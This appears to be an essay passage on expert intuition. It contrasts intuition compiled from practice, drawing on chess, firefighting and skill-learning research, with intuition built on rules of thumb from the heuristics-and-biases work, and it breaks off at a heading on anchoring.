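# Two Kinds of Expert Intuition and Whether First-Principles Reasoning Can Check Them

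## What is meant by intuition in an expert

Intuition is the ability to reach a judgement without being aware of the steps that led to it. A physician looks at a patient and senses that something is wrong before any test results come back. An editor knows that a sentence is off and only later finds the reason. Experts in most fields sometimes work this way. In *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009), the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein start from what they call the obvious fact that professional intuition is "sometimes marvelous and sometimes flawed". Kahneman had spent much of his career running experiments in which intuitive judgement failed, while Klein had studied fire commanders and other professionals whose intuition worked. They expected to disagree but mostly did not, in part because they had been studying different things that were both called intuition.

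### A chess move and a business hunch

Viswanathan Anand, five-time world chess champion, told Tyler Cowen on the podcast Conversations with Tyler in 2023 that he had been an intuitive player when he was young. He very often found the correct move, but "if you pin me as to why, I didn't really know". Magnus Carlsen, who took the world title from Anand, gave Business Insider much the same account in *Chess champion Magnus Carlsen told us how he decides to make a move*, saying that he thinks and then suddenly makes a move without knowing why. He doesn't know what lies behind his intuition either, and said only that "it's there" in an interview reported in The Local's *Carlsen* (2014).

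Jeff Bezos, the founder of Amazon, used the same word in Amazon's letter to shareholders for 2018. He wrote that Amazon Web Services (AWS), which rents computing power and storage to other organisations, began with "a hunch" and that no customer had asked for it. By the time of the letter, AWS had annualised revenue of $30 billion. Customers also hadn't asked for the Echo, a voice-controlled speaker that Amazon launched in 2014. Bezos thinks market research would have been useless because anyone offered a talking cylinder for the kitchen in 2013 would have said no.

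The most obvious difference between the two cases is how much each person could learn from earlier outcomes. A grandmaster has seen many thousands of positions and found out how they ended, often within the hour. Carlsen says that when he plays a bad move, he sees why it is bad as soon as he has made it. Bezos had no earlier cloud-computing companies to learn from, and each of his bets took years to show results. He did have some guidance for the Echo, which he traces to Amazon's long work on product recommendations and the cloud, as well as to the computer in *Star Trek*, but he had not seen many earlier smart speakers succeed or fail.

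The time scale differs too. Carlsen's move comes to him instantly, while Amazon held to its hunches for years, through constant rebuilding. Bezos writes that the Prime membership scheme and a warehousing service for independent sellers also went ahead on "intuition and heart", after much internal debate. By intuition he seems to mean a conviction that went beyond the evidence, however long it took to form. He describes the Aurora database differently. Amazon had clear reasons to build it from the start, because customers had complained loudly about the price and terms of the databases they were using, and the success of its cheaper alternative did not surprise the company.

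Neither man's intuition was always right. At a tournament in Tilburg in 1991, Anand beat Garry Kasparov, Anatoly Karpov and Gata Kamsky, but also lost to all three. He blames his volatility, saying he would get excited about a position, speed up and miss things. Amazon started work on the Fire phone around the same time as the Echo, and the phone failed. Bezos argues that one big winner can pay for many losers. That is a reasonable case for backing hunches when a company has money to spare, but it is little evidence of how good any single hunch is.

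### What makes a judgement intuitive

Kahneman and Klein describe intuitive judgements as those that come to mind on their own. The person is not aware of the cues that prompted them, and so has not assessed whether those cues are valid. Gerd Gigerenzer, in *The Intelligence of Intuition*, gives an example that needs no special training. A native English speaker who hears "I could not agree to you" knows at once that something is wrong, but may be unable to name the rule.

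In *Understanding intuition*, the management scholars Viktor Dörfler and Fran Ackermann (2012) drew a longer list of features from the research literature. They describe the process as rapid, effortless and outside deliberate control. They also call it "alogical", meaning that it does not follow the rules of logic but need not contradict them. In their account, the result concerns a situation as a whole, and the person feels confident of it but cannot say how they reached it or point to evidence for it.

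In all these descriptions, an intuitive judgement is one that comes to mind without the person being aware of the steps or cues that produced it. Such judgements are usually also made quickly, easily and with confidence.

All of these marks describe how a judgement arrives, not where it came from or whether it is right. A grandmaster's sense that an attack will work and a juror's sense that a witness is lying can both come instantly, without being sought, and with full conviction, though the grandmaster has had thousands of such judgements corrected and the juror perhaps none. Introspection does not help, because according to Kahneman and Klein, people "have no way to know where their intuitions came from".

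Gigerenzer would object to a definition that leaves out where an intuition comes from. He defines an intuition as a feeling that rests on long experience, appears quickly and has an unconscious rationale. He includes experience to distinguish intuition from whim, a sixth sense and the voice of God. Under his definition, a snap judgement by someone with no relevant experience is not an intuition, so the definition partly settles whether intuition deserves trust. Dörfler and Ackermann at first believed that intuition appears only in people with a high level of expertise, but came to think that expertise characterises *valuable* intuition and does not help to tell intuition from anything else. Leaving expertise out of the definition is better for anyone who wants to find out how accurate experts' intuitions are.

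Psychologists often contrast intuition with deliberate thought by describing two systems. "System 1" is a label for mental operations that run automatically, without intention and almost without effort, such as hearing tiredness in a familiar voice on the phone. "System 2" is a label for operations that a person controls and has to work at, such as multiplying 17 by 24 or turning left into heavy traffic. System 2 operations draw on limited attention and include monitoring one's own judgement, so people monitor themselves less well when they are busy with another demanding task. Intuitive judgements come from System 1, but an expert at work generally uses both systems. A promising option comes to mind automatically, and the expert then mentally runs through it to see whether it would succeed. Gigerenzer doubts that mental processes fall into two such clusters. He thinks the familiar story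 of fast error and slow correctness comes from experiments on undergraduates doing unfamiliar tasks. This is a good objection to treating System 1 as the source of mistakes, but a weaker objection to using the labels only for automatic and deliberate processing.

Everyday speech also confuses intuition with instinct and guessing. An instinct is inborn, as when a baby startles at a loud noise without having learned to, whereas intuitions about chess positions or companies depend on things a person has learned, well or badly. A guess lacks the conviction of an intuition. Someone who calls heads on a coin toss has no sense that heads is the right answer.

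Emotion is harder to separate from intuition. Dane and Pratt (2007), in *Exploring intuition and its role in managerial decision making*, define intuitions as "affectively charged judgments", and a firefighter who feels that a house is very dangerous presumably feels some dread. But the judgement, unlike the dread, is a claim about the house that is true or false depending on whether the floor gives way. Dread can also occur without a judgement of danger, as when a nervous flyer is terrified but judges the aeroplane to be perfectly safe.

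Business people tend to call intuition "gut feel". In *The Role of Investor Gut Feel in Managing Complexity and Extreme Risk*, Huang (2018) studied investors in young companies, who rely on it heavily. Huang describes their gut feel as a mixture of emotion and thought that draws on expertise, and found that it did not rest on the rapid, unconscious impulse that much earlier work had assumed. If that is right, some of what executives and investors call intuition falls outside the definition, because they know they are weighing things up. Bezos's hunches may belong partly in this group.

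### Two senses of the word

Intuitions can be sorted by origin into two kinds. A **compiled intuition** comes from the stored results of earlier calculation, or from patterns that the person has learned from many cases with feedback. Anand's moves are a typical example. A **heuristic leap** goes beyond what the person has learned from such cases, and it can happen in two ways. The person may apply a rule of thumb, which psychologists call a heuristic. This is a simple procedure that ignores part of the information and is usually good enough, such as choosing the fuller of two restaurants in a strange town. Or the person may have an insight, a solution or new idea that appears suddenly and whole, often with a feeling of certainty, as when the answer to a riddle comes to mind after ten minutes without progress.

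Kahneman and Klein draw nearly the same line. They separate intuitions that come from specific experience, which Klein studied, from intuitions that come from simplifying heuristics, which Kahneman studied. They consider the heuristic kind less trustworthy, though by no means always wrong. Their scheme differs in how it treats insight. They think creative intuition also consists of finding valid patterns in memory, which a few people do far better than others, so they classify it as skill. This view draws on the psychologist Herbert Simon's claim that intuition is nothing more than recognition.

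Other researchers, including Dane and Pratt, exclude insight from intuition altogether. Zander, Öllinger and Volz (2016) report in *Intuition and Insight* that the predominant scientific accounts treat intuition as gradual and insight as a sudden break. Dörfler and Ackermann instead divide intuition into intuitive judgement, which people use to make decisions, and intuitive insight, which produces new knowledge. They point out that reports of creative discovery mention all the usual features of intuition, and they argue that whatever fits the definition has to count as intuition. This seems right as an argument about the name, but experiments have to settle whether insight works by the same mechanism as a grandmaster's recognition.

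The border between compiled intuitions and leaps is not sharp, and Dörfler and Ackermann's criticism of two earlier schemes helps show why. Miller and Ireland divided intuition into "automated expertise", the unconscious application of learned rules, and the "holistic hunch", an unconscious synthesis of diverse experiences. But a hunch can only combine experiences that the person has had. Crossan and colleagues contrasted expert intuition, which relies on past patterns, with entrepreneurial intuition, which concerns new possibilities. Dörfler and Ackermann reply that expertise and enterprise are different dimensions, and that a person needs some expertise to be enterprising.

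Both objections to the split between compiled intuitions and leaps are partly right. The Echo was a leap, but it drew on years of machine-learning work. The further a judgement goes beyond the cases the person learned from, the more of a leap it is. That distance also varies by subject, even for one person. Gigerenzer gives the example of a professional tennis player, who may have excellent intuitions about the forehand but poor ones about where to invest the prize money.

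### Intuition and first principles

Explicit reasoning has premises and steps that a person can state and others can inspect one by one. First-principles reasoning is explicit reasoning that derives its conclusion from basic premises instead of from precedent, analogy or authority. For example, an executive would be reasoning from first principles if they worked out what rented computing would cost from server prices, electricity prices and the number of hours that machines are idle, but not if they copied a successful rival.

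Some of the philosophers who most valued first-principles reasoning considered it complementary to intuition. René Descartes recognised two routes to knowledge, intuition and deduction, and held intuition to be the more fundamental because it supplied the self-evident truths from which deduction started. Immanuel Kant also looked for a certainty that did not depend on experience. His word for intuition, *Anschauung*, comes from a German verb for seeing.

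Gigerenzer credits the sciences with breaking the link between intuition and certainty, though David Hume and others had anticipated them. In the nineteenth century, the physiologist Hermann von Helmholtz described perception as unconscious inference. The perceiver has no direct contact with the world and, without noticing, infers what is there from cues. This let Helmholtz explain both why perception is so good and why it is subject to illusions. In the twentieth century, the psychologist Egon Brunswik described the mind as an intuitive statistician. Intuition was now understood as uncertain inference learned from experience.

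*Intuition in Kahneman and Tversky's psychology of rationality* (2014) describes a further change in the late twentieth century, when the idea arose that intuitions are fast, automatic cognitions that psychologists should explain by rules of thumb. Kahneman and his collaborator Amos Tversky held this view, as did many of their critics, including Gigerenzer.

The older picture still poses a problem for checking intuition by argument. Any argument rests on basic premises, and if these seem obvious for reasons that nobody can state, they are intuitions too. The argument may then be no more reliable than the judgement it was meant to test.

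Definitions cannot settle how each kind of intuition works, how often it is right, or, since the two feel alike, how an expert or someone taking the expert's advice can tell which kind is at work. Nor can they settle which to trust when an argument from first principles conflicts with an intuition. The answer may be quite different for a grandmaster's move than for a bet like AWS, because an argument is a useful check only if its errors do not come from the same source as the errors of the judgement.

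## Intuition as stored calculation and experience

A calculation repeated often enough can come to feel like simply seeing the answer. Descartes described how to bring this about deliberately in *Rules for the Direction of the Mind*, which he left unfinished in the 1620s. He supposes that he has worked out, one at a time, how a quantity A relates to B, B to C, C to D, and D to E. He still cannot see how A relates to E, because he has to remember the earlier links while he looks at the later ones. In Rule VII, he proposes running through the chain repeatedly in one continuous movement of thought, until he passes from the first link to the last so fast that he hardly needs memory and seems to grasp the whole chain at once. He recommends the exercise again in Rule XI because it makes the conclusion more certain and increases what the mind can hold.

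This is the purest case of a compiled intuition, since every step was explicit before Descartes compressed it. Descartes warns that if even a small link in the chain is missing, the conclusion loses its certainty. But someone who takes in the whole chain at a glance will find it hard to notice a gap in the middle, and running through it faster will not reveal a gap they missed the first time.

### From counting to remembering

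Descartes thought that this kind of practice relieves memory of work, but in an influential modern account, practice shifts work to memory. Logan (1988), in *Toward an Instance Theory of Automatization*, studied this shift with an invented task, alphabet arithmetic, in which people judge whether equations such as G + 4 = K are true. Beginners don't know these sums by heart, so they count through the alphabet (H, I, J, K). Each step typically takes them 400 to 500 milliseconds, and everything else takes about a second per equation.

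Logan trained people to add the numbers 2, 3, 4 and 5 to each of ten letters. With a true and a false version of every sum, there were 80 problems, and each person saw every problem 72 times over twelve sessions. By the end, adding a large number took hardly any longer than adding a small one, which suggested that people had stopped counting. In a thirteenth session, they were tested on letters from the half of the alphabet they had not practised. They became much slower, and each extra step again added about 400 milliseconds. Logan concluded that they had learned particular answers rather than a better way of counting.

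His explanation rests on three assumptions. Paying attention to a problem stores it in memory. Paying attention to it also retrieves whatever is already stored about it. Each encounter leaves a separate trace, which Logan calls an instance, instead of strengthening a single record. When a problem comes up again, counting therefore races against all the stored traces, which also race against one another, and the person gives whichever answer arrives first. On the first encounter there are no traces, so counting wins. After thirty encounters there are thirty traces, and the fastest will usually beat the count even if a typical one would not. In Logan's simulations, which covered a range of speeds for both processes, the slow procedure won only 21 per cent of the time after 16 presentations and 16 per cent after 32, although neither the procedure nor any single act of retrieval had become faster.

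The race also explains the shape of the learning curve. In tasks as different as rolling cigars and proving theorems in geometry, response time falls with practice according to a power law:

RT = a + bN^(−c)

Here RT is the response time and N is the number of times the person has met the problem. The fastest time practice can reach is a, the time practice can save is b, and c determines how quickly the time falls. For true equations that added 2, Logan's best-fitting values were a = 384 milliseconds, b = 2,052 milliseconds and c = 0.317. The formula gives 2,436 milliseconds for the first encounter, about 1,370 for the tenth and about 910 for the seventy-second. The first nine repetitions save more than a second, and the next 62 save less than half a second. For true equations that added 4, where a = 0, b = 3,643 and c = 0.238, the time falls from 3,643 milliseconds at the first encounter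 to about 1,320 at the seventy-second.

Accumulating traces produce this kind of curve because each new trace is another chance of a very quick retrieval, but the quicker the best time already is, the less likely the next trace is to beat it. Logan also derived the prediction, which no rival theory made, that the spread of a person's response times should shrink with the same exponent c as the average. His data fitted this well except on the problems that added 5, where times dropped suddenly after about 24 presentations. Several people said they had deliberately memorised those problems because they were the hardest. When Logan tried the task himself, he remembered G + 5 = L from his own name, Gordon Logan.

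That sudden drop later prompted a dispute about whether people ever stop counting. In *Scrutinizing Patterns of Solution Times in Alphabet-arithmetic Tasks Favors Counting over Retrieval*, Thevenot, Dewi and colleagues re-examined results Logan had published with a colleague. The time per extra step had fallen from 486 to 45 milliseconds, which seemed too fast for counting. But without the problems that added 5, the figure was about 125 milliseconds, roughly the speed at which people can recite the alphabet silently. Thevenot and colleagues then trained 19 students for 25 sessions instead of twelve. When they left out the problems that added the largest number, bigger additions still took longer. They concluded that practice had made counting faster rather than replacing it. The results of Logan's thirteenth session are compatible with this conclusion, because someone who has practised going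 from A to B to C has not practised going from P to Q to R.

Rickard (1997), in *Bending the Power Law*, agreed with Logan that memory takes over from calculation but rejected the idea of a race between them. He had people practise an invented operation in which 4 # 17 means subtracting 4 from 17, adding 1 and then adding 17, which makes 31. By about the sixtieth exposure to each problem, they had switched entirely to memory. The power law fitted the calculation trials and the memory trials separately, but it did not fit all the trials together. Rickard explained this by proposing that people can carry out only one method at a time and choose it at the start of each problem.

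Psychologists also disagree about whether people solve ordinary sums such as 4 + 3 by fast counting or from memory. Thevenot and Barrouillet (2020), in *Are small additions solved by direct retrieval from memory or automated counting*, argued that adults count, and that critics of this view had left out some of the relevant problems. Andras and Macizo (2026), in *Problem-size effect in 6 and 12-year-old children*, tested 61 children and found evidence for memory. With doubles such as 4 + 4, larger sums took the younger children longer, but this difference had disappeared by the sixth grade. *A Computational Model of Basic Addition Solving* (2026) describes a learner whose counting gets faster with practice while memory builds up, and who picks whichever method should take less time. The model reproduces the finding that adults memorise the larger alphabet problems first, and it still uses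 both methods at the end of training. A mixture of this kind seems the most likely answer.

A person can check such an intuition whichever side of the dispute is right. The answer feels as though it simply came, whether the person remembered it or counted too fast to notice, but the person can still slow down and count again. Logan points out that adults who know their sums by heart never lose this ability. Checking is useful because a wrong answer, once memorized, would come back as readily as a right one.

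### How a method becomes fast

A stored answer doesn't help with a problem the person has never met. John Anderson (1982), in *Acquisition of Cognitive Skill*, explained how a method for solving problems can also become fast. He called the process knowledge compilation, by analogy with compiling a computer program, which translates human-readable code into instructions the machine can run directly.

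A learner starts with facts about the task. A geometry textbook, for example, might give the rule that two triangles are congruent if two sides and the angle between them match. The student can recite the rule, but to apply it has to keep it in mind, compare it with the diagram part by part and work out what to do. This is slow and takes up most of the student's attention.

Practice changes the knowledge in two ways, which Anderson called proceduralisation and composition. Proceduralisation builds the rule into an action of the form "if the situation looks like this, do that". The student can then draw the conclusion on seeing the matching sides and angle, without recalling the words of the textbook. Composition merges steps that always follow one another. Someone who rings a new friend at first recalls and dials the digits one at a time. Later some of the digits come together, and eventually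 the intention to ring the friend sets off the whole sequence. Further practice adjusts which situations trigger the action and strengthens the actions that work.

This theory explains why an expert may be unable to give reasons. After compilation, the student is no longer aware of the intermediate results and so can't report them. Anderson's theory also implies that a practised method should carry over to new cases. Logan took the thirteenth session as evidence against this for alphabet arithmetic, but he allowed that such theories may apply in other domains. They probably have to apply in domains like radiology, since a radiologist never sees exactly the same X-ray twice.

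### Patterns on the chessboard

Much of what experts know comes from experience rather than calculation. In the 1940s, the Dutch psychologist Adriaan de Groot asked chess players to think aloud while they chose a move. Grandmasters quickly identified the most promising moves, which mediocre players often did not consider. De Groot also showed players a position briefly and asked them to rebuild it from memory. Masters could do this almost perfectly after seeing it for as little as five seconds.

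To study how chess masters remember positions, William Chase and Herbert Simon (1973), in *Perception in Chess*, had a master, a strong amateur and a beginner rebuild positions, and timed the placing of each piece. The players placed pieces in bursts, separated by pauses of more than about two seconds. Pieces within a burst were usually related, for instance because one defended another or because they stood side by side. Chase and Simon inferred that players store such groups as single units, which they called chunks. Everyone can hold only a few units in mind at once, but a master's units contain more pieces. When Chase and Simon scattered the pieces at random, the master's advantage disappeared, so it could not have come from a better memory in general. Gobet and Chassy, in *Expertise and Intuition*, report that later experiments did find a small advantage even with random positions. They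 attribute it to familiar patterns that turn up by chance, since a master knows more of them.

Kahneman and Klein give the usual estimate that a chess master can recognise 50,000 to 100,000 patterns at sight. The estimate goes back to a computer simulation rather than a direct count. Simon and Kevin Gilmartin (1973) gave a program roughly a thousand patterns and measured how many pieces it could put back on the board from memory. The program remembered less than a master does, so they extrapolated to the number of patterns needed to match one and arrived at between 10,000 and 100,000. Simon and Chase thought about 50,000 was plausible, partly because a good reader recognises a similar number of words after a similar amount of practice. Gobet and Chassy point out that the simulation never reached the level of a master and that its programmers had selected the patterns for it. The figure is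 best taken as a rough order of magnitude.

In Simon's theory, players also learn to connect patterns with actions, which gives them intuitions about what to do. For example, a certain arrangement of pawns in front of the king may immediately bring to mind an attack that starts with a bishop sacrifice. Gobet and Chassy add that a move found this way is often good in similar positions but may not be the best one in the current position.

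Chunks turned out to be too small to explain everything masters do. Strong players sometimes see a whole board as one familiar type of position, and they memorise positions faster than chunk theory allowed. Fernand Gobet and Simon therefore proposed in 1996 that a chunk that recurs often enough grows into a template. A template has a fixed core, such as the pawn structure from a particular opening, and slots for details that vary, such as which square a knight is on. In their theory, forming a new chunk takes about 8 seconds but filling a slot takes a quarter of a second, so a master who recognises the type of position can memorise it quickly by filling in the details.

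Gobet and his colleagues tested these ideas with a program called CHREST, which learns by moving a simulated eye over positions from master games. It takes in at most 25 squares at a time and isn't told which patterns matter. Its eye rests on a spot for 272 milliseconds on average, against 260 for human masters, and it covers the important squares in similar proportions. A related program, CHUMP, also learned which moves go with which patterns, so it could play chess by recognition alone. It played badly, though it did better in positions that call for a general judgement than in those that depend on an exact sequence of moves. CHUMP had learned only a small part of what a master knows, but its poor play fits the evidence from human players, who choose better moves when they have time to look ahead.

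### Fire commanders and the first workable option

Chess players can at least sit and think. Klein and two colleagues wanted to know how the commanders of firefighting crews make good decisions when they have no time to compare alternatives. Their original hypothesis was that a commander compares just two options. This turned out to be wrong, because the commanders usually thought of only one. Klein called what they did recognition-primed decision making, and it works as follows:

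1. The commander recognises the fire as one of a familiar type, which brings a plausible course of action to mind.
2. The commander imagines carrying out this action at this particular fire, looking for anything that would go wrong.
3. If nothing does, the commander gives the order.
4. If the plan has a flaw, the commander tries to repair it. If that is difficult, the commander turns to the next most plausible option and imagines that one.

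Imagining the action gives commanders a chance to reject their first, intuitive idea. The procedure depends on that idea being good, and Gobet and Chassy cite some evidence that it tends to be. In a study by Klein and others, the first move chess players thought of was usually good enough, and in a later study the same was true of handball players choosing what to do with the ball.

Recognition can also mean noticing that a situation does not fit a familiar pattern. In *Sources of Power* (1998), Klein describes a lieutenant whose crew was spraying water on what appeared to be a kitchen fire. The fire hardly responded, and the living room was hotter and quieter than it should have been. The lieutenant ordered everyone out without knowing why, and the floor collapsed soon afterwards because the main fire was in the basement beneath them. He attributed his decision to extrasensory perception.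 Klein argues that the heat, the quiet and the failure of the water did not match any kitchen fire the lieutenant had experienced. This explanation is much more believable, but Klein based it on an interview after the event, when both men knew about the basement.

The research on commanders is better evidence of how they decide than of how often they are right. Kahneman and Klein acknowledge that studies of this type mostly identify experts by their colleagues' opinions and a history of successful outcomes. Fire services have nothing comparable to chess ratings, which are based on wins and losses.

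### Three origins of a compiled intuition

Simon summed up his view in *Making Management Decisions* (1987), where he called intuition and good judgement "analyses frozen into habit". The phrase describes Descartes's chain of relations and the alphabet sums very well, but it describes CHREST badly, because CHREST picks up regularities in the positions it scans without analysing anything. An expert's quick judgement may come from steps the expert once worked through, from patterns nobody ever put into words, or from rules somebody else taught. These origins feel the same to the expert, but they leave very different material for anyone who tries to retrace the judgement.

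An expert who once worked through the steps behind an intuition can usually recover them. In his essay *There's More to Mathematics Than Rigour and Proofs*, the mathematician Terence Tao divides a mathematical education into three stages. Students first learn from examples and hand-waving. At university they learn to work precisely and formally, and come to distrust their earlier way of thinking. Usually towards the end of graduate school, they become comfortable enough with the formal theory to return to intuition, now supported by that theory. Someone at this last stage may calculate informally with infinitely small quantities, but can turn the calculation into a rigorous proof when needed. Tao thinks rigour should "destroy bad intuition while clarifying and elevating good intuition". His stages describe a career rather than an experimental result, but they supply a practical test. A mathematician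 who cannot produce the proof when asked may have only first-stage intuition left.

Two computational models show how slow reasoning might train quick judgement. In *Amortized Inference in Probabilistic Reasoning*, Samuel Gershman and Noah Goodman (2014) observed that people face many related questions, so working out every answer from scratch would be wasteful. They proposed that the mind reuses the results of earlier inferences. Thomas Anthony, Zheng Tian and David Barber (2017) applied a similar idea to the board game Hex in *Thinking Fast and Slow with Deep Learning and Tree Search*. Their program searches slowly through possible sequences of moves to find a good one, and a neural network learns to predict the search's choice. The trained network can then suggest a move at once. It also guides the next round of searching, which produces better moves for the network to learn from. Anthony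 and his colleagues compare the network to human intuition and the search to deliberate thought. The search does check the network, but not fully independently, because a search guided by the network may miss a good move that the network has wrongly rated as poor.

When an expert has learned patterns that nobody ever put into words, there are no earlier steps of reasoning to go back to. Nurses in a neonatal unit could recognise infections in babies before blood tests detected them, but could not at first say how. Experts asked for their reasons will often give some, but introspection does not reveal where an intuition came from, so even good reasons may have played no part in the judgement. Outsiders can try to identify the cues by going through particular cases in detail. Otherwise they have to check how often the expert's judgements of this type have been right, and whether the setting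 offered reliable patterns to learn.

Intuition can also come from rules that other people taught. Gobet (2017), in *Three Views on Expertise*, notes that a rule first learned as an explicit statement can later produce an unconscious skill. One of his chess examples is the advice to put a rook on an open line. He also quotes a player who recognised that a position came from a certain well-known opening, and so "instantly saw" that a sacrifice on one side of the board would lead to checkmate. This player can state the rule and apply it to new games, but may never have worked out why it holds. Retracing the judgement leads back to a book or a teacher, so it is useful to ask what evidence the author or teacher had. If ten physicians share a hunch because they all trained under the same professor, their agreement adds little evidence beyond the professor's own judgement.

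Most real judgements draw on all of these sources. A grandmaster has worked out some lines at home, absorbed others from thousands of games and read about many more. It may be possible to reconstruct only part of such a judgement, which is a reason to be careful when an expert can defend only part of a conclusion.

### Is an expert's response really stored analysis?

The management scholar Henry Mintzberg rejected Simon's formula. In *The Rise and Fall of Strategic Planning* (1994), he argued that analysis takes things apart, whereas a new strategy has to combine things into a new whole. Formal procedures can rearrange a company's existing categories, but in his view they cannot create new ones. If such synthesis cannot come from analysis, the intuition behind a new strategy cannot be frozen analysis.

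Gobet and Chassy's theory answers part of Mintzberg's argument, although they did not write it in reply to him. A template can cover a whole chessboard, but the player builds it from smaller chunks, one glance at a time. A person can therefore come to see a situation as a whole through a process that handles only parts. This does not explain where new strategies come from. De Groot thought that intuition not only reproduces old solutions but also combines elements into new ones. Mintzberg seems right that Simon's formula is too narrow for intuition in general, but it still describes well some compiled intuitions, which do not have to produce anything new.

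The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus and his brother Stuart, an applied mathematician, objected more radically, denying that stored analysis explains even routine expertise. In *Mind over Machine* (1986), they describe five stages of skill. Novices follow rules without regard to context. Advanced beginners start to consider the situation, and competent performers make deliberate plans. Proficient performers understand a situation intuitively but still have to think about what to do. Experts see what to do as directly as they see the situation, and when things are going normally, "they do what normally works". On this view, experts don't run through the old rules at high speed, just as an adult cyclist doesn't run through a parent's instructions.

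The brothers also argued that chunks alone can't explain why a player thinks of one move in particular, since a chess position contains several chunks and each may suggest a different move. Gobet and Chassy reply that this is a familiar problem with known solutions. CHUMP, for instance, chooses a move by combining the number of chunks that suggest it with how often it has accompanied them.

Gobet and Chassy offer several kinds of evidence against the idea that experts respond only to whole situations. A chess master's eyes move from one part of the board to another, which suggests that masters put the position together part by part. Masters also have a small advantage with random positions, which is hard to explain if they respond only to wholes, because a random position is not a meaningful whole. In physics, experts think about problems more abstractly than novices do, whereas the Dreyfus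 theory predicts a move from the abstract to the concrete. Gobet and Chassy also mention that Deep Blue beat the world champion Garry Kasparov by searching, although Hubert Dreyfus had argued that such programs could not play at expert level. Deep Blue's win refutes his prediction about machines, but it gives little evidence about how Kasparov was thinking.

Gobet and Chassy also question an experiment that the Dreyfus brothers reported. An international master had to add up numbers read aloud to him during a game, and still "more than held his own" against a slightly weaker player. The brothers took this to mean that experts can play well without conscious planning. Gobet and Chassy object that the report omits how far apart the players were in strength and whether the master played worse than usual. In controlled experiments with larger samples, a second task that occupied the players'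 attention clearly led to worse moves.

Gobet later wrote that the brothers had denied that experts search or think analytically. Stuart Dreyfus and Rousse (2018) call this a caricature in *Commentary on Fernand Gobet's (2018) "The Future of Expertise"*. They point to a section of *Mind over Machine* about how experts deliberate when they are unsure. In it, a chess master who senses an opportunity examines sequences of moves and judges the resulting positions intuitively, putting "calculation in the service of intuition". They also quote an earlier paper in which Stuart Dreyfus argued that such calculation is not crucial, because strong masters still play at expert level with ten seconds per move.

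The protest is fair, but it leaves open how much deliberation contributes. *Beyond intuitive know-how* (Tsai, 2022) explains that the Dreyfus side recognises two types of deliberation. People who have no intuitive grasp of a situation fall back on general rules, while people who do have one may test its limits or imagine alternatives to it. The Dreyfus side places the first type below the level of expertise and the second above it, so neither is part of expert performance itself. Critics reply that planning and monitoring often improve what experts do, even when all is going well. Tsai suggests that the Dreyfus side could answer that such performances are not examples of expertise in their sense. That answer would save the theory only by making it true by definition.

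The two sides also disagree about what experience leaves behind. According to Tsai, the Dreyfus brothers came to believe that successful behaviour changes the connections between neurons, so that a similar situation produces a similar response, and that the brain keeps no separate records of past situations. Some psychologists who reject the rest of the Dreyfus theory would accept something like this. Rickard, for example, thinks that practice strengthens one general record of each problem, while Logan thinks it adds separate records. An intuition counts as compiled on any of these views, because the person has learned it from many cases. But if the Dreyfus brothers are right, an expert who once reasoned step by step may no longer have those steps in any form, and has to construct the reasoning from scratch when asked for it.

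Gobet compares three positions on whether experts can give reasons for their decisions. Hubert Dreyfus held that a master who plays an intuitive move may be unable to reconstruct the reasoning because there was none. The philosophers Barbara Montero and C. D. A. Evans hold that experts follow rules consciously and can always justify what they do. Gobet thinks experts can justify some of their decisions but not all, because they often rely on cues that are unconscious or hard to put into words. He also distinguishes how experts reach a decision from how they defend it. A grandmaster who explains a move after the game may therefore give a sound argument that played no part in finding it. The argument can show that the move was good, but it is poor evidence about whether to trust the grandmaster's next intuition.

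## Intuition as a rule of thumb

People often have quick, confident intuitions about matters they have no experience of. Someone who has never predicted a stranger's university grades will readily do so from one striking fact about the stranger's childhood. Psychologists in two research programmes have tried to explain these intuitions. Kahneman and Tversky began the first, known as heuristics and biases, and used people's errors to work out which rules of thumb people were following. Gigerenzer, who leads the second, looks for simple rules that work well in the real world, which he calls fast and frugal heuristics.

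### Answering an easier question

*Judgment under Uncertainty* (Tversky and Kahneman, 1974) compares rules of thumb with the way people judge distance, which is based partly on how sharp an object looks. This usually works because distant objects do look less sharp, but it also causes predictable errors. People overestimate distances in haze and underestimate them on clear days.

Kahneman and Frederick (2002), in *Representativeness Revisited*, proposed that many rules of thumb work by attribute substitution. A person trying to judge one property of something instead judges another that comes to mind more easily, and takes the result as the answer to the original question, usually without noticing.

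*Maps of Bounded Rationality* (Kahneman, 2003) illustrates this with a survey that asked students how happy they were with life in general and how many dates they had had in the past month. When the happiness question came first, the correlation between the answers was only 0.12, on a scale where 0 means unrelated and 1 means a perfect match. When the dating question came first, the correlation was 0.66. Kahneman thinks the dating question evoked feelings about romance, which many students then reported as their general happiness.

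He considers an experiment about an imaginary student called Tom W. the most direct evidence. A personality sketch described Tom as intelligent, orderly, uncreative and not much interested in other people. One group ranked nine fields of study by how closely Tom resembled a typical student in each. A second group, all graduate students in psychology, ranked the fields by how likely Tom was to be studying them. The two groups' average rankings correlated at 0.98, even though some of the fields that suited Tom had very few students and the experimenters had told the second group that the sketch came from unreliable tests. The second group had apparently judged resemblance instead of probability.

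### Predicting Julie's grades

In *The Marvels and the Flaws of Intuitive Thinking*, Kahneman (2011) gives an example in which the substitution produces a number. Julie is about to graduate from university, and she read fluently when she was four. What is her grade point average (GPA) on the American scale, which goes up to 4.0?

People find this easy because they can match the strength of one thing to the strength of almost anything else. They can even say how many storeys a building would need for its height to match how advanced Julie's reading was. Two storeys seems too few and 25 may be too many. They choose a GPA the same way, by looking for one as impressive as reading fluently at four.

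Suppose that only about 2 per cent of children read as well as Julie did at that age. This puts her roughly two standard deviations above the average, where a standard deviation is a measure of how widely a group is spread out. Statisticians write this as z = 2. Suppose also that the average GPA is 3.1 and the standard deviation is 0.4. Matching then gives Julie a GPA that is also at z = 2:

3.1 + 2 × 0.4 = 3.9

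This would be the best prediction only if early reading predicted grades perfectly. If the correlation between them is 0.3, the best prediction is z = 0.3 × 2 = 0.6, which gives:

3.1 + 0.6 × 0.4 = 3.34

Julie is probably still a better student than average, but many other things have affected her grades since she was four. Statisticians call this kind of prediction regressive because it moves towards the average, and it should move further when the evidence is weaker.

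*Intuitive Prediction* (Kahneman and Tversky, 1977) describes an editor who makes the same mistake. The editor likes a manuscript better than 19 out of 20 recent novels of its type, and so predicts that it will sell in the top 5 per cent. But the editor would surely admit that book sales are very hard to predict. If the editor's impressions had nothing to do with sales, the best prediction for every book would be the average. Kahneman and Tversky report that this error is common among experts too, and that people who know the statistics still make it.

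### Anchoring

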